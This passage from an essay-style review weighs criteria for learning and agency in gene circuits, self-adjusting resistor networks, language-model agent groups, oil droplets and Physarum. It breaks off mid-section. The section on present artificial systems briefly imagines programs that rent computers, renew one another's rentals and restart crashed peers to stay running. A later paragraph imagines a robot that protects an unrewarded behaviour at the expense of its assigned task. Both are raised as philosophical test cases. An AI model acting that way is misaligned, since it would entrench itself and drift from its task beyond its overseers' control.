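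$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \alpha S - \gamma I, \qquad \frac{dG}{dt} = \frac{\beta S}{1 + I^2} - \lambda G$$

Here $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are the maximum rates of production, and $\gamma$ and $\lambda$ are the rates of loss. In the simulated example, the repressor disappears a hundred times more slowly than the fluorescent protein.

Like the film, this circuit has one leaky memory. Its repressor does more than take up room, because the response gene reacts to it, so the circuit meets the condition that a system must use its memory trace, which the film arguably does not. The circuit might still fail a test of stimulus specificity. The repressor blocks the response gene directly, so a second signal acting through the same gene would probably also produce a weak response, and the circuit would look exhausted. Pla-Mauri and Solé simulated only one kind of stimulus, so they did not test this.

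For sensitisation, they made the repressor block a different protein, which normally limits production of the receptor. Each pulse then leaves the cell with more receptors, so the next pulse produces a brighter glow. When the repressor also blocked the fluorescent gene, the response rose over several pulses and then fell. Stentor's response to weak taps followed by strong ones also rose and then fell, and Gershman's laboratory attributed the rise to conditioning. The circuit produces the same shape of curve with only one kind of stimulus, so the shape alone is not evidence of conditioning.

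In the circuit for spaced stimuli, the signal triggers production of an activator, which switches on the fluorescent gene and outlasts the signal. Pla-Mauri and Solé explain the advantage of spacing with a simplified version, in which the gene is fully on when the activator is above a threshold of 1 and off otherwise. Time is measured in units of $1/\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the activator's decay rate. A single dose that raises the activator to 8 keeps the gene on for $\ln 8 \approx 2.1$ units. If the signal comes as two half-doses one unit apart, the activator falls from 4 to about 1.5 before the second half-dose raises it to 5.5. The gene then stays on for 2.7 units in total, and the peak glow rises from 87.5% to about 93% of the maximum.

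Spacing the doses helps because a gene that is already fully on can't respond to more activator, so much of a single large dose has no effect. If the doses are too far apart, the light fades between them and the advantage disappears. Kukushkin and colleagues saw longer-lasting light in human cells after spaced pulses, and this may therefore require little more than a slow activator and a response with an upper limit.

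Building the circuits would be difficult because the memory has to last from one pulse to the next. *E. coli* can divide about every two hours, which dilutes the repressor roughly as fast as the circuits work. Experiments on living cells have come closer. Smart and colleagues describe one in which Bonzanni and co-workers stimulated human kidney cells with light, and the voltage response across the cell membrane declined with repetition and recovered with rest. But the cells' own potassium channels appear to have caused part of the decline, so the engineers had not designed all of the memory.

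### Circuits that adjust their own resistors

A habituating system can only learn to respond less. *Supervised learning in physical networks* (2020) describes coupled learning, a rule with which a trainer can teach a network many different responses. Dillavou, Stern and colleagues built an electrical network that follows a version of this rule without a central processor (*Laboratory Demonstration of Decentralized, Physics-Driven Learning*, 2021).

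The network consists of adjustable resistors, called edges, that meet at nodes. A trainer applies voltages to the input nodes and measures the voltages at the output nodes. The voltages settle almost immediately into the pattern that dissipates the least power, so no processor has to calculate the outputs.

During training, each edge compares two states of the network. In the free state, the trainer fixes only the inputs. In the clamped state, the trainer also holds the output slightly closer to its target. If the free output is $V_F$ and the target is $V_T$, the clamped output is

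$$V_C = V_F + \eta\,(V_T - V_F)$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the nudge. Each edge then changes its conductance $G$, which is the inverse of its resistance, according to the voltage drop across it in the free state, $d_F$, and in the clamped state, $d_C$. *Physical Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the rule as

$$\Delta G = \alpha\,(d_F^2 - d_C^2)$$

where $\alpha$ is the learning rate. The rule is local because an edge needs no information about the target or about any other edge.

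The smallest useful example has two edges in a line. The upper edge connects a 1 V input to the output, and the lower edge connects the output to ground. Both have a conductance of 1, so the free output is 0.5 V. If the target is 0.4 V and $\eta$ is 0.5, the trainer holds the clamped output at 0.45 V. With $\alpha = 1$, the edges change as follows:

| Edge | Free drop | Clamped drop | Change in conductance |
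|---|---|---|---|
| Upper | 0.50 V | 0.55 V | $0.5^2 - 0.55^2 = -0.0525$ |
| Lower | 0.50 V | 0.45 V | $0.5^2 - 0.45^2 = +0.0475$ |

The output voltage equals the upper conductance divided by the sum of the two conductances. It therefore moves from 0.5 V to $0.9475 / 1.995 \approx 0.475$ V, a quarter of the way to the target. Further steps bring it closer. When the free output reaches 0.4 V, the free and clamped voltage drops are equal and the edges stop changing.

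A circuit cannot be in the free and clamped states at once, and storing one state for later comparison would require extra memory. Dillavou and colleagues avoided this by building two identical networks, one free and one clamped. A small comparison circuit on each edge raised or lowered the edge's resistance in both networks by one of 128 steps. This circuit relies on the voltage drop across an edge having the same sign in both networks, which was nearly always the case. *Physical Neural Networks Need Nonlinearity, Amplification, and Suppression for Learning* (2026) warns that when such a sign condition fails, the update can push the network in the wrong direction and even reverse its learning.

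The laboratory network had 16 edges. After training on 30 iris flowers, it sorted 120 others into three species with over 95% accuracy, compared with 98% for a standard statistical method. The researchers also removed an edge every 100 training steps until almost a third of the network was gone. The error often jumped, but further training reduced it again.

When the researchers moved the target of a two-edge network up and down, its output followed in both directions, so fatigue is not a plausible explanation for this learning. The resistances also meet the conditions for a memory trace, since they carry information about the training, determine the later response and can change again. However, the network loses old tasks quickly. When it returned to a task after learning others, its error started about as high as before.

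### Scaling up in simulation

The largest networks of this type that anyone has built with transistors as edges have 32 of them, like the one in *Analog Physical Systems Can Exhibit Double Descent* (2025). Transistors let a network learn relations that a network of simple resistors cannot. Pandey, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive local learning in large nonlinear analog circuits*, used detailed circuit simulations to find out how much larger networks might learn:

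| Task | Edges | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Tell useful radar returns from the upper atmosphere from useless ones | 147 | 69 of 71 test cases correct |
| Recognise handwritten digits | 1,247 | 353 of 360 test images correct |
| Predict the next word from up to seven preceding ones | 13,664 | New grammatical sentences from a 122-word vocabulary |

Adding electrical noise and differences between transistors reduced accuracy on the digits only from 98.1% to 96.9%. This suggests that the rule could tolerate the faults of real hardware.

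The results provide less evidence about how well a local rule can coordinate the inside of a large network. The digit and language networks have no hidden nodes (nodes between the inputs and the outputs), so every edge touches an output that the trainer nudges. The radar network has five hidden nodes, but almost all the adjustment took place next to the outputs. The control voltages of the edges leading into the hidden nodes changed by only 4.7 millivolts on average, compared with hundreds of millivolts for the other groups of edges.

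In theory, networks without hidden nodes are also easier to train. *Target-Clamped Contrastive Learning in Nonlinear Resistive Networks with Monotone Elements* (2026) proves that a related method always reaches the best available settings in such networks if the trainer holds the outputs exactly at their targets. Pandey and colleagues only nudged the outputs, so the proof does not directly cover their results.

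The language network also relied on some learning that did not come from the local rule. Each word entered the circuit as 16 numbers derived from SciBERT, a language model trained in the ordinary, centralised way.

### What the trainer contributes

The trainer may seem to be a central controller, because the network contains no information about the desired response until the trainer supplies it. Without the trainer's nudge, the free and clamped states are identical and no edge changes.

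In the network that Dillavou and colleagues built, the trainer applies the same simple formula at each output, however many edges lie behind it. The trainer does not work out how any edge should change, whereas the training procedure for an ordinary neural network calculates a change for every connection. It is therefore fair to say that the edges adjust themselves without a central processor, though the network still relies on a central trainer to learn.

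Pandey and colleagues gave the trainer more to do. For the language network, it converts all 122 output voltages into probabilities $p_i$ and then moves each output by

$$\delta\,(q_i - p_i)$$

where $\delta$ sets the size of the nudge and $q_i$ is 1 for the correct next word and 0 for every other word. Each nudge depends on all the outputs, because the probabilities must add up to 1. The trainer thus collects information from many parts and uses it to direct them, as a central controller does, although it acts only on the outputs.

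The training resembles Pavlov's conditioning of dogs, since the input occurs together with an imposed output and later produces nearly the same output alone. But this trainer has to measure the network's output to choose the nudge, whereas Pavlov could feed a dog without measuring its saliva. Unlike these networks, dogs also learn from their surroundings without a trainer. These differences weaken the possible reply that the trainer, like Pavlov, is outside the system that learns.

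Other forms of central help are easier to remove. Dillavou and colleagues used a common clock to set when the edges changed. Wycoff, Dillavou and colleagues (2022), in *Desynchronous Learning in a Physics-Driven Learning Network*, let the edges change at different times. This did not harm performance in simulation and improved it in the laboratory. Guzman, Ciarella and Liu (2025), in *Unsupervised and probabilistic learning with Contrastive Local Learning Networks*, simulated a network that learns from images of handwritten digits without being given the correct answers, though something outside the network still has to present the images.

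### Central training and decentralised running

A cellular automaton is a grid of cells, each of which updates its state from the states of its neighbours. In a neural cellular automaton, as Najarro, Espeseth and colleagues (2026) explain in *Conversable Complexity*, the update rule is learned rather than written by hand.

Developers usually train this rule centrally. For example, a training program can start the grid from a single active cell, run it for a while and compare the result with a target picture. The program then works backwards to find how each number in the rule should change, and gives every cell the same new rule. After training, the cells form the picture using only local information.

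| System | While it runs | While it is trained |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary neural network | No unit directs the others | A central procedure calculates every change |
| Neural cellular automaton | Each cell responds to its neighbours | A central procedure usually calculates the shared rule |
| Self-adjusting circuit | The voltages settle physically | Each edge adjusts itself after an outside trainer nudges the outputs |

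A neural cellular automaton may redraw its picture after someone erases part of it. This is not evidence that it has learned from the damage, because its trained rule may already produce the repair. Better evidence would be that it repaired the same damage faster the second time, and not just because the first repair was incomplete. Any trace of the earlier damage would then have to be in the states of the cells, since the rule stays the same.

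Central training could produce a rule that lets cells store such traces, just as evolution gave Stentor the ability to habituate. Anything the automaton learned later would still be its own learning. But the knowledge already in its rule came from the training program, so a test of the automaton's learning has to measure how its behaviour changes while it runs, not just how capable it is.

### Language-model agents that share a record

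Groups of language-model agents can combine centrally trained models with a memory that changes while they work. Najarro and colleagues describe agents that keep files between sessions and share a store of tools and skills. The models are largely static because developers fix their weights (the numbers that training adjusts) before the agents start work.

Suppose a group finds that a database contains outdated prices. One agent writes this in a shared record, and the next day the group uses a different database. If $w$ stands for the fixed weights, $r$ for the record and $s$ for the present task and surroundings, the probability of the group's next action $a$ is

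$$P(a \mid w, r, s)$$

If the agents start each session afresh, the discovery can affect them the next day only through $r$ or other changes they have made to their surroundings.

The models have not learned anything lasting, because without the record they would use the old database again. Text that a model reads during a session can change its answers, but only until the software clears that text. The record contains the information but has no effect unless an agent opens it. Only the whole system, made up of the models, the record and the software that connects them, meets both definitions of learning. Its behaviour changed because of experience, and it now carries information about the world in a form that influences what it does. It therefore makes most sense to attribute the learning to the whole system, although this does not yet make the group an agent.

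In *Process-Constituted Intelligence*, Richardson, Varlet and colleagues (2026) argue that intelligence consists in the process of attempting, failing and revising, and that this process changes whoever carries it out. They hold that an agent's memory files only display such a change. This is convincing for the models, whose weights stay the same, but less so for the whole system. The paper lists trails and foraging histories as biological examples of work that continues over time, but classifies agents with memory as only displaying this feature. Trails and files are both traces outside the individual, so the difference must lie in how the agents use the files.

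Najarro and colleagues suggest editing or removing records and replaying the same situation. This would show whether the agents relied on the note about the database, but not whether the group had learned from its own experience. If an experimenter had written the note, a group that had never used the database would avoid it just as reliably. Researchers would also need to know how the information entered the record.

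### Running the standard tests on a group

A limited search found no habituation test on a group of language-model agents with a shared record, and it is unclear whether anyone has tried to condition such a group. *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents* (2026) describes a fairly close test. It gives an agent many tools that do the same job, changes which of them work without telling the agent, and examines whether the agent changes its approach. The test measures how flexibly an agent abandons a habit, but does not test habituation or conditioning in a group.

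To test for habituation, an experimenter could send agents the same harmless false alarm at regular intervals and count how many stop work to investigate. If fewer did so over time, the experimenter would send a different alert to check whether the agents had stopped responding to alerts in general, perhaps because a long list of messages had crowded out the latest one. Repeating the original alert after a pause would test for spontaneous recovery.

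The group might fail the test for habituation because what it learned did not fade. If one agent wrote "ignore this alert" in the record, the response could stop at once and never recover, since a written note is permanent. The group would then lack spontaneous recovery, a necessary hallmark of habituation, even though experience had changed its behaviour. The test would correctly rule out habituation, but anyone who used it as a general test for learning would get a false negative.

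Conditioning would make a better test. The signal could be a meaningless code in the group's log, and the outcome could be a tool failure shortly afterwards. If the agents began to switch to a backup tool when the code appeared, they might have learned the relation. The code should be meaningless because ordinary warning signs may have appeared in the models' training data. An unpaired control would show whether frequent failures alone made the agents more cautious.

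The experimenter could then replace all the agents with fresh copies and give only some of them the record. If only the copies with the record switched tools when the code appeared, the record would contain the trace. But those copies would never have experienced a pairing, and they might be following one sentence that an earlier agent wrote. The experimenter could give a second group only this sentence to measure how much of the response came from reading an instruction.

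## Agency as self-maintenance

A system can learn without being an agent. The circuit of adjustable resistors learned to sort irises, but nothing happens to it when it sorts a flower wrongly, whereas a bacterium that keeps swimming away from its food starves. Some philosophers and biologists think this difference makes the bacterium an agent. Its activity keeps it alive, so some ways of acting are better for it than others. On this view, agency depends on how a system is organised, so a system isn't an agent just because an observer can predict its behaviour by ascribing goals to it.

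### The three conditions

*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out three conditions that are meant to be jointly sufficient for agency, though no two of them are sufficient.

The individuality condition requires the system to define its own boundary. A table, a lamp and a computer form a "workplace" only because an observer groups them together. In an agent, each process must depend on at least one other process in the system and enable at least one other, and it must tend to run down if isolated from the rest. For example, a cell's enzymes help build its membrane, and the membrane keeps the enzymes together. The cell also depends on the sugar around it, but that sugar is part of the environment because it doesn't depend on the cell.

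The second condition, interactional asymmetry, requires the system to be the source of its interaction with the environment. It need not supply the energy, since a gliding bird acts although the wind carries it. Statistical measures of influence don't settle the matter either, because a diver and someone who falls off the same cliff move through the air in almost the same way. What matters is whether the system changes the conditions under which it and its environment affect each other. If $S$ is the state of the system and $E$ the state of the environment, then

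$$\frac{dS}{dt} = F_Q(S,E), \qquad \frac{dE}{dt} = G_Q(S,E), \qquad \Delta p = H_T(S), \quad p \in Q$$

The first two equations are symmetrical, as each side affects the other under a set of conditions $Q$. The third adds the asymmetry, because the system changes $p$, one or more of those conditions, during some period $T$. The diver's leap replaces solid ground with free fall, and gravity then causes the rest of the movement. Barandiaran and colleagues admit that the modeller often chooses what to treat as a changed condition and what as an ordinary variable.

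The normativity condition requires the system to regulate the interaction according to norms that come from its own organisation. Unlike a planet following the law of gravity, a cell can fail to do what it must to stay alive. A Parkinson's tremor meets the first two conditions because it comes from the person's own body, but it follows no norm. When a cat warms her kitten, the interaction satisfies one of the kitten's norms, but the cat regulates it, so the kitten does not meet the condition.

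### Regulation without a central controller

None of the conditions requires a part that directs the others. Mutual dependence among processes is enough to define the individual, and the norms follow from what the whole network needs to continue. Barandiaran and colleagues go further and argue that the regulation must not come from a central controller, because a part that follows a fixed norm regardless of the rest of the system's state acts on the system like an outside constraint.

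This argument works against a part that works independently of the rest, such as a timer that releases food into an aquarium, but it is much weaker against a central controller that collects information from the other parts. Signals about hunger and thirst change what a brain makes the body do, so the body's needs can still determine the norms. The three conditions therefore allow agents without a central controller, but they don't give a good reason to deny agency to animals with brains. Barandiaran and colleagues leave open how to classify a reflex, which can help an organism survive even though its mechanism works independently of the rest of the body.

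*A Matter of Time* (López-Díaz and Gershenson, 2026) describes a dispute about whether a multicellular organism needs a regulatory centre to be an agent. Arnellos and Moreno argued in 2015 that it does. Newman and colleagues objected in 2025 that this requirement might exclude plausible agents such as placozoans, tiny flat animals without neurons.

### Six cases

Barandiaran and colleagues assess only one of the six systems in the table below, the bacterium. The other five verdicts come from applying their conditions to what is known about each system.

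| System | Defines its own boundary | Source of the interaction | Norms from its need to persist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Candle flame | Partly | No | It can go out, but it does nothing to prevent this |
| Thermostat | No | In a limited sense | No |
| Self-propelled oil droplet | Disputed | Partly | Disputed |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| *Physarum* | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot that recharges itself | No | Yes | Partly |

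The flame comes surprisingly close to meeting the individuality condition. Its heat melts and vaporises the wax, the burning vapour produces more heat, and the rising hot gas draws in fresh air. Each process stops without the others. López-Díaz and Gershenson would still deny that the flame is autonomous, because it doesn't produce or repair the things that keep it in order, such as the wick. The flame also fails the second condition, because when the wax runs low it shrinks but can't switch to another way of interacting with its surroundings.

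A thermostat turns the heating on and off, but its parts hold together whether or not it is working, and a user chooses the temperature. If the room freezes, the thermostat has failed by the user's standard, though this usually doesn't threaten its own existence.

The robot is harder to exclude. It measures its battery, breaks off its work and drives to a charger, and if it fails, it can no longer act. Barandiaran and colleagues require this kind of feedback between what a system does and whether it can continue. But a flat battery leaves the wheels, sensors and program as they were, and someone can recharge the robot months later. A bacterium that runs out of energy can no longer repair its membrane and eventually falls apart. Dormancy blurs the contrast, because dried *Physarum* can revive after a year. But it then has to rebuild a working plasmodium from its own material, whereas the robot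 never rebuilds anything.

A bacterium counts as an agent under the self-maintenance criterion when its chemotaxis (movement along a chemical gradient) depends on its metabolism. If the cell followed a substance whether or not it could use it, its behaviour would be closer to a reflex, and its status as an agent would be less certain.

*Physarum* meets the criteria for self-maintenance more easily. It produces its own membrane and tubes, moves by changing where and how strongly it contracts, and weighs food against the danger of light. Its boundary is still unclear, because a cut fragment can live on its own, which means each half of an uncut plasmodium already contains every process it needs. The requirement that isolated processes run down therefore identifies *Physarum* as self-maintaining without determining whether an uncut plasmodium is one individual or several joined together.

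The partial scores suggest treating agency as a matter of degree. *Naturalising Agent Causation* (Potter and Mitchell, 2022) does this by proposing eight criteria that a system can meet to different degrees. Four of them resemble the 2009 conditions: a system uses energy to keep itself apart from its surroundings, persists over time, is active without outside prompting, and has norms that apply to it as a whole. A fifth, holistic integration, requires the parts to work together so closely that their separate contributions don't explain what the system does.

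Of the remaining three criteria, historicity means that the system's past helps to explain its present behaviour, which connects agency with memory. Multiple realisability means that many microscopic arrangements could produce the same state of the whole. Low-level indeterminacy means that the microscopic physical details do not completely fix what happens next. Indeterminacy would be very hard to test on *Physarum*, or on anything else, and it makes agency depend on an unsettled question in physics. Potter and Mitchell need it to show that whole organisms, as well as their molecules, can cause things, but it isn't needed just to distinguish a bacterium from a thermostat.

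### The droplet that follows a gradient

Oil droplets show why behaviour alone is not enough to decide whether the three conditions hold. In experiments by Martin Hanczyc and his co-workers, droplets of nitrobenzene containing oleic anhydride moved through a strongly alkaline solution. The anhydride reacts with water at the droplet's surface to form oleic acid. This makes the surface tension uneven, which sets the oil flowing, and the flow brings fresh anhydride to the surface. The droplet moves until the anhydride runs out, and it can absorb more if the surrounding liquid contains any.

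These droplets can follow a gradient of acidity, much as bacteria follow a gradient of food. They can find the shortest path through a maze if the experimenter places a suitable chemical at the exit. Solving a maze is therefore poor evidence of agency in *Physarum* too, at least when a chemical trail leads to the goal.

Brancazio and Meyer, in *Minimal Model Explanations of Cognition*, argue that the droplets' resemblance to bacteria is superficial. To assess whether the droplets show cognition, they define it as the coupling of sensing and movement to meet a system's existential needs, which is close to the normativity condition. They say the chemical that attracts the droplet is not a source of energy, and approaching it does nothing to maintain the droplet. They also cite Bich and Moreno, who pointed out that the gradient directly controls the droplet's direction.

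A bacterium uses much more machinery to respond to a gradient. It detects chemicals with an estimated 8,000 receptors and compares present with past concentrations using two feedback cycles that work at different speeds. The result affects how it swims. But Brancazio and Meyer would accept a much simpler mechanism if it served the system's needs.

Brancazio and Meyer make the same argument about memory. A droplet's trail of chemical waste affects its later movements, as a *Physarum* plasmodium's slime does. *Physarum* usually avoids its slime but will cross it when no fresh ground is left, and they take this flexibility as a sign that its needs govern the response. The droplets in the experiments they discuss showed no such flexibility. Their evidence about *Physarum* is weaker than they suggest, because a lack of fresh ground is a fact about the surroundings. Comparing starved and well-fed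 plasmodia on the same slime would better test whether the organism's needs matter.

Matthew Egbert, whose work Brancazio and Meyer discuss, sees a stronger case for agency in the droplet. He suggests that the individual is the surface reaction together with the flow and movement it causes, rather than the whole drop of oil. This pattern is precarious, unlike the drop, which remains a drop after the reaction stops. The reaction runs faster in more alkaline liquid, and the flow carries the droplet towards such liquid. The pattern therefore moves towards surroundings that favour it, as the three conditions seem to require.

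Brancazio and Meyer reply that any benefit is accidental and that only the reaction at the surface produces the movement, without regulation by the whole system. The objection about accident adds a condition to the 2009 definition, which covers whether a change helps to maintain the system now but not how the arrangement arose. The objection about regulation is stronger, because the reaction that needs maintaining is also the process that moves the droplet. The droplet therefore cannot change its behaviour while the reaction continues as before, whereas a bacterium can stop swimming without stopping its metabolism.

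A faster reaction also may not help the pattern persist, since it presumably uses up the fuel sooner. Experimenters could put fresh fuel on one side of a dish and more alkaline liquid without fuel on the other. If droplets low on fuel went to the fuel while those with plenty went to the alkaline side, Egbert's case would be much stronger. If all of them followed the alkalinity until they stopped, they would be following a gradient without regulating anything.

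### Anticipation as a further condition

López-Díaz and Gershenson think that self-maintenance is not enough for agency, even when it comes with goals. They separate four properties that other writers often run together:

| Property | What the system does |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Produces and maintains the structures that its own processes depend on |
| Goal-directedness | Tends towards states in which it can survive, and returns to them after a disturbance |
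| Agency | Uses an internal structure of its own making to adjust its interaction with the environment in the light of what may happen |
| Open-endedness | Creates new ways of sensing, acting or judging success |

A cell that pumps out salt after it has begun to swell is restoring itself. By this standard, it would be an agent only if it also anticipated changes in the surrounding water, adjusting its pumps beforehand because an earlier event had altered its internal state.

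For López-Díaz and Gershenson, an agent's anticipation must come from a structure that the system itself produces, maintains and revises. Anticipation alone is common in machines. A heating system, for example, can learn how long a house takes to warm up and start early enough to reach the right temperature by seven o'clock. They would not call it an agent, because its manufacturer supplied the sensors and its user set the goal.

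López-Díaz and Gershenson place the 2009 definition among theories that identify agency with robust goal-directedness, and object that such theories cannot distinguish a cell's norms from those an observer reads into a thermostat. This is unfair to Barandiaran and colleagues, who explicitly exclude norms imposed from outside. The two accounts disagree more narrowly, over systems that only correct disturbances after they occur. Such a system could be an agent by the 2009 definition but not for López-Díaz and Gershenson. Even here the accounts are close, because Barandiaran and colleagues allow an agent to respond to a mild imbalance and thereby avoid a more serious threat.

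López-Díaz and Gershenson derive anticipation from the way a self-producing system unfolds in time. Its structures act, decay and get rebuilt at different speeds, so what it produced earlier affects what it can do next. They express this with conditional probabilities such as

$$p(\phi_{t+\tau} \mid A_{t+\tau}, C_t)$$

where $\phi$ is a process in the system, $A$ the material it works on, and $C_t$ something the system made a time $\tau$ earlier. However, this expression describes dependence on the past, which the one-number model of habituation also has. Anticipation requires that the trace carry information about what is likely to happen and that the system use it in time. The mathematics allows this but doesn't show that every self-producing system does it, and López-Díaz and Gershenson accept that they need experiments to find out which ones do.

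### Why Physarum is a test case

*Physarum* suits such experiments because it challenges any theory that makes agency depend on a nervous system or centralised control. Its sensing and acting are also hard to separate, since the contractions that respond to food help move the cell towards it. López-Díaz and Gershenson ask whether its internal oscillations help determine what it does next, beyond the effect of present stimuli. They cite a 2026 model by Gyllingberg and co-workers, in which calcium oscillations, diffusion and mechanical forces explain a range of behaviours.

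The experiment with regular cold spells seems to support attributing agency to *Physarum*, since something inside the organism must have timed its response to a spell that never came. If that was only a set of synchronised oscillators, the objection is weaker here than in a test of conditioning, because the organism produces and maintains the oscillators itself. However, the experiment does not establish that slowing down early benefits the plasmodium. If slowing down has no benefit, the oscillators affect behaviour without helping the organism to survive, and the result is not evidence of agency in this sense.

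López-Díaz and Gershenson propose disrupting the calcium oscillations or the mechanical feedback while leaving the food gradient in place. If the plasmodium could then no longer act adaptively, this would support the claim that its internal state guides it. But calcium probably also helps drive the contractions, and a plasmodium that can barely move will fail every test, whether or not it anticipates anything. A convincing experiment would have to change the timing of the oscillations without weakening them.

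### Whether agency can be measured

According to López-Díaz and Gershenson, DiFrisco and Gawne (2025) object that biological agency is an empty label. If no experiment could distinguish an agent from a system with ordinary mechanisms for stabilising itself or predicting events, calling an organism an agent would add nothing to a description of those mechanisms.

López-Díaz and Gershenson reply with a set of proposed measurements. The Semantic Closure Index estimates how far a system maintains the parts that connect its sensing with its actions. If $W_i$ is the importance of part $i$ for survival, then

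$$\text{SCI} = \frac{\sum_i W_i\, a_i\, b_i}{\sum_i W_i}$$

Here $a_i$ is 1 if the system itself produces or maintains the part, $b_i$ is 1 if disturbing the part disrupts the connection, and each is 0 otherwise. Suppose a self-charging robot relies on a battery gauge (importance 5), a sensor for finding the charger (3), and a wheel controller (2). All three work, but a factory made them and technicians maintain them, so the index is 0. If the robot could rebuild its sensor from raw materials, the index would be $3/10 = 0.3$. A bacterium makes its own receptors and should score close to 1.

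A second measure is the flow of information between sensing and acting. It is high when what a system senses predicts its actions and its actions predict what it will sense. Engineered controllers can score well on this, as López-Díaz and Gershenson acknowledge, so it means little without the first measure. It is also awkward to apply to *Physarum*, the organism for which they recommend it most, because researchers must divide the plasmodium's activity into sensing and acting. One reason for choosing *Physarum* was that it has no clear division between the two.

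The test for anticipation has two parts. Researchers first use the system's surroundings and immediate reactions to predict whether it will remain viable, then add its internal state and measure how much the prediction improves. Next, they disrupt that internal state and measure how much more this impairs the system's self-preserving behaviour than a control disruption that causes similar general damage. Both results must be positive. If only the first is, the internal state may be a by-product that doesn't affect behaviour, and if only the second is, it may be part of ordinary feedback.

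These proposals make the theory open to refutation. For example, López-Díaz and Gershenson say that their measures would be too permissive if they gave high scores to certain synthetic vesicles. These chemical compartments grow, reproduce and may pass on variations, but nothing suggests that they anticipate. The scores for vesicles, *Physarum* and the other test cases are so far only expectations, and López-Díaz and Gershenson describe the measures as preliminary.

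The index also depends on where researchers draw the system's boundary. If they count the robot and an automated workshop that rebuilds all three parts as one system, the index rises from 0 to 1 even though the robot has not changed. López-Díaz and Gershenson want researchers to declare the boundary in advance and repeat the analysis with other plausible boundaries, which would limit this problem. A sceptic could still accept every measurement and ask why researchers should call the combination "agency" instead of reporting self-maintenance and anticipation separately. The reply shows that the claims are testable, but it leaves open whether biologists need the word.

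### Whether present artificial systems fail

López-Díaz and Gershenson conclude that a trained language model on its own lacks the required organisation. It doesn't make or maintain its hardware, energy supply, training, sensors or effectors, and it has no norms arising from a need to survive.

Some items on this list are weaker evidence than others. No organism makes the sunlight that its food chain depends on, and no bacterium directed the evolution that shaped it. The strong part of the argument is that the model does not rebuild anything it runs on. When nobody is using it, its weights remain on a disk without any activity by the model. The self-adjusting circuit fails for the same reason. It recovered from the loss of edges only because the researchers kept training it, and the missing edges did not grow back.

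A network of programs could come closer. Suppose several programs run on rented computers, and each stops when its rental expires. They earn money, renew one another's rentals and restart any program that crashes. Each running process depends on others and enables others, and all would run down if isolated. This network might count as an individual under a literal reading of the 2009 definition, and its norm would be to stay in operation. López-Díaz and Gershenson would point out that people still build and repair the computers. But they allow that a language model could be part of a larger embodied system that regenerates what it needs, and the whole system would then be the agent.

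Xenobots, which researchers assemble from living cells, are another kind of exception. Each cell maintains itself and so may well qualify as an agent, but it is an open question whether the assembled body also repairs and reorganises its own ways of sensing and acting. The conclusion that present artificial systems do not qualify is therefore well supported for ordinary machines and for language models on their own, but less so for systems built from living material. Nobody has yet established this conclusion with the proposed measures.

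### Whether an agent has to be alive

All the clear successes so far are organisms. One explanation is that agency requires life, or at least a chemical system that produces itself. Barandiaran and colleagues attribute such a view to Ruiz-Mirazo and Moreno, in which the minimal autonomous agents are chemical systems that actively control the conditions of their own maintenance. Chemistry matters on this view because a cell's parts constantly decay, so the cell must keep working or cease to exist. A machine faces no comparable danger unless a designer adds it.

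A more moderate position is that researchers should look first to biology. Moreno, in *On Minimal Autonomous Agency*, distinguishes the simplest agent we know from the simplest that could exist, which might be synthetic. He argues that even those who want to build agents ultimately need to study how living things came to be agents. This is advice about research, and it allows for agents that are not alive.

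Barandiaran and colleagues hold that life is sufficient for agency, at least when an organism has to regulate its interaction with its surroundings, but not necessary. The processes that sustain each other could instead be habits, loops of sensing and movement, or patterns of activity in a brain. Nail-biting is a plausible example. Each repetition strengthens the tendency to do it again, which leads to more repetitions, and the habit fades if the person stops for long enough. Biting sustains the habit but can harm the body, so what the habit needs to persist is not simply what the organism needs.

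Self-maintenance alone is not enough for agency, as a worn track across a lawn shows. People walk along the track because it is worn, and their walking keeps it worn, so neither the track nor the walking would last long without the other. The track is not an agent because it does nothing to change how people interact with it. If grass begins to cover it, it cannot attract more walkers. A habit would count as an agent only if it changed the person's behaviour in ways that protect the habit. This is difficult to show because the person's brain is involved in everything the person does.

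When researchers connect a simple simulated robot's sensors and motors to a medium that its movements reshape, self-maintaining patterns of sensing and movement appear. Some of these patterns seem to adjust to changes in their surroundings in ways that help them persist. The danger to them is less convincing than the danger to a cell, because a programmer wrote the rules of the medium. But evolution shaped the rules by which habits form in a brain, and few people would conclude that habits therefore don't maintain themselves.

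None of the three conditions refers to chemistry, so those who think agency requires life need a further argument. They can't rely on precariousness alone, because habits are precarious too. López-Díaz and Gershenson also allow agents of any material, but they require the system to physically regenerate the structures it depends on, which neither a habit nor a simulated pattern does by itself.

The disagreement matters for robotics because, if self-maintaining patterns of behaviour can qualify as agents, engineers could create an agent without building a robot that repairs its own body. The agent would be the pattern, and the robot would relate to it roughly as a body relates to a habit. To look for such a pattern, researchers could stop rewarding a behaviour that the robot has repeated many times. If the robot changed its other activities in ways that preserved the behaviour, even if it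 then performed its assigned task less well, the behaviour would have a norm that no engineer had given it.

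## Agency as behaviour predicted by goals

A chess program does nothing to keep itself in existence, so it is not an agent by the self-maintenance criterion. But the easiest way to predict its next move is to assume it wants to win. This is Dennett's intentional stance, in which an observer works out what a system ought to believe and want in its situation and expects it to act accordingly. If agency means only that such predictions work well, a system can be an agent regardless of what it is made of or where its goals came from.

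Dennett contrasts the intentional stance with the physical stance, which predicts a system's behaviour from the laws of physics and its physical make-up, and the design stance, which predicts it from how the system is designed to work. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses several of his examples, including a falling stone and a game-playing computer. Saying that the stone wants to reach the ground doesn't explain why it follows a parabola, so Newton's laws do better. The intentional stance does better for the computer. The Go program AlphaGo, for instance, contains a network that can choose strong moves without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would be mostly a long list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and predicts a good deal.

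The third example, a thermostat, is a borderline case. "It turns on the heating when the room is too cold" and "it wants the room to be at the set temperature" are about equally simple and lead to the same predictions. Dennett described the thermostat as the simplest artefact that can sustain the intentional stance. It is a problem for any criterion based on prediction because neither description is clearly better.

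### Comparing goals with mechanical rules

Orseau and colleagues turned the choice between stances into a calculation. A "device" description is a rule that gives the system's response to each situation. An "agent" description is a goal, together with the assumption that the system usually chooses one of the best actions for reaching it. The observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal odds and then applies Bayes' rule:

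$$P(\text{agent} \mid \text{behaviour}) = \frac{M_g}{M_g + M_d}$$

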